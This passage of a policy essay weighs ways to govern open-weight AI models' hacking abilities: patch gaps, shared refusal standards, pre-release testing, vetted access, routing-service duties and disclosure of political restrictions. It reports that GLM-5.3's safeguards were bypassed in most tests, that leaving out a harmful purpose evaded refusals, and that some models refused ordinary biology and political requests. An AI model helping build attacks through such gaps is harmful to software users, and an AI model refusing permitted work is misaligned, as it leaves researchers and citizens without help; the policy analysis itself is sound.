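Real repairs are also less steady than in the example. Some owners never install updates, so their systems remain vulnerable however long the delay. Attackers can also use a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not reached users. It built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. A company that gets early warning of a flaw therefore also has to deliver the fix quickly once the fix is public.

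There is some evidence that defenders use the delay. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that organisations Anthropic trusted with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before similarly capable models became widely available. But flaws still have to be fixed after they are found, and the researchers work for Anthropic, whose release policy this result supports.

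The delay ends permanently once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model. According to the House committees, removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. Removing them may not be necessary, since Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on.

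Many attacks also don't need the most capable model. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in autumn 2026 used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Restricting the best American models would not have prevented that. But access to a model doesn't make every attacker effective. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June that much of the AI-generated attack code researchers had seen in use was not very good (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*).

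### A minimum standard that rivals share

American and Chinese companies could agree on a short list of requests that all their models must refuse, such as help with making a biological weapon. The case for this is that both countries would suffer from such misuse, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest. Some American models would have to change too, including one that almost never refused RefusalBench's openly harmful prompts.

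Countries could most easily agree to restrict requests that state a harmful purpose, but attackers can leave the purpose out. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without saying why. A rule strict enough to block those ten tasks would also block security professionals who do the same work legitimately.

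Training open-weight models to refuse would not be enough, because users can remove the refusals. The standard would have to cover the training text or the decision to publish the weights, which would be harder for outsiders to check. One capable developer outside the agreement could undermine it. Governments might also disagree about which harms belong on the list, since China's Interim Measures ban threats to national unity in the same article as terrorism.

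Such an agreement is politically unlikely soon. The House committees recommend working with allies and penalizing companies that copy American models. Rivals have made agreements before without trusting each other, but they would need a way to verify this one.

### Testing before the weights are public

Testing a model before release gives the developer a chance to withhold the weights, which it can't recall later. Z.ai writes on the *GLM-5.3* page that as it scaled up post-training, the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". This is a good argument for testing, because a developer that skips it may not know what the model can do when it releases the weights.

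There is little time to test a model before its weights are published. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their preliminary findings on 23 July, but neither could order Moonshot to wait. UK AISI published its comparison of K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 a month after K3.1 Pro's weights came out. Such findings help defenders prepare, but they can't keep the ability from attackers unless the testing body can delay the release.

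Developers can also change a model after testing it. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights. The effect could last longer than that of training the model to refuse. K3.1 Pro still matched Mythos 5 in UK AISI's simulated attacks, but those tests did not cover building attacks from individual software flaws, where the cut may have had more effect.

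Opponents of mandatory testing can point out that a delay also keeps the model from defenders and businesses that want to run it privately. UK AISI warns about the risks of open-weight models but also credits them with supporting safety research and giving users a base that providers can't change or withdraw. Testing only the most capable models would preserve most of these benefits. The US government's voluntary framework, however, exempts open models.

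### Vetted access and shared information

Vetted access lets defenders start repairs while the safeguards still hold back others. In the repair example, avoiding a two-month wait cuts exposure by more than 80%. The hacker in Uren's case only had to claim he was authorised, and a provider that asked for evidence would have had a better chance of stopping him.

Critics object that vetting lets a few companies decide who may use the best tools. That objection grows stronger as open-weight models improve, because vetting then holds back fewer attackers.

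Providers could also tell each other about dangerous accounts and methods. This would help against operators who split a task between companies and people who move to another company after a ban. The House committees recommend sharing threat information.

Sharing information about attackers among AI companies can harm legitimate users. If one company wrongly flags a security researcher, every other company might shut the researcher out too. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing evidence of an attack instead of a list of banned people, and by letting users appeal. American companies are unlikely to share much with Chinese ones, and nobody can report what happens on a self-hosted model.

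### Duties on routing services

A routing service is well placed to notice users switching models because it can see a request fail with one model and succeed with another. Governments could require it to verify customers who use the models most capable of hacking, or to report accounts that repeatedly resend refused attack requests to other models.

Detecting customers who switch models to get around a refusal would mean inspecting their prompts, which many of them send in confidence. Most switches between models happen for innocent reasons, such as price or an overloaded model. Someone with a harmful purpose could avoid detection by opening accounts directly with two companies or by self-hosting a model. In China, records of switching could identify people looking for political information that Chinese models won't give. Checking identities for a small group of high-risk services would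 expose fewer people than monitoring every refusal.

### Explaining political restrictions

The Oversight Board's proposals address political speech. Suzor asks AI companies to disclose how they train and test their models, and when legal restrictions or government pressure have probably influenced an answer. He also wants companies to check for possible harm to human rights in advance, and independent experts to assess models continuously. He warns that without these measures, "censorship-by-proxy" could extend the effects of restrictive laws to people those laws don't cover.

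Disclosure would make switching models more useful. A user who learns that a foreign law shaped a refusal has good reason to try another model. A notice about slant would help even more, because users can rarely tell from an answer alone that it is slanted.

The company has to provide the explanation, because a model's own account of why it refused is unreliable. A company can accurately report that its filter blocked an answer under a particular law, but it can't always tell whether state media in the training text made an answer more favourable to a government. Chinese companies may also be unable to admit the influence of their country's political rules without breaking them. The proposal is therefore most practical for filters and written policies, and independent audits would have to cover the rest.

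### If every model refused the same things

If all models had the same restrictions, switching between them would no longer help attackers, but it would no longer help other users either. Suppose model A blocks 300 of 1,000 requests and model B blocks 50, with 15 in common. A person who can use both models can get answers to all but those 15. If each company adopted the other's rules as well as its own, both models would block 335.

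If every model refused whatever any one of them refuses, many of the additional refusals would be mistakes or political restrictions. Hugging Face's investigators would have had no model to analyse their attack log. Biologists whose ordinary protein designs Kimi K2.6 refused could not have used Llama 3.3 instead. Nobody could have switched from Claude to Grok to write a flyer criticising Thailand's king. Readers outside China would have lost the American models' answers about Tiananmen.

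A shared list of restrictions would also make bad restrictions harder for researchers to detect. The Oversight Board could tell that some models' refusals to write flyers criticising certain rulers were unnecessary partly because other models wrote the same flyers. If every model had refused, the refusals might have looked like a limit of the technology or a reasonable precaution. A shared list would do the least damage if it restricted only help that could cause grave harm and that almost nobody needs for a legitimate reason. That would exclude political speech and most security work.
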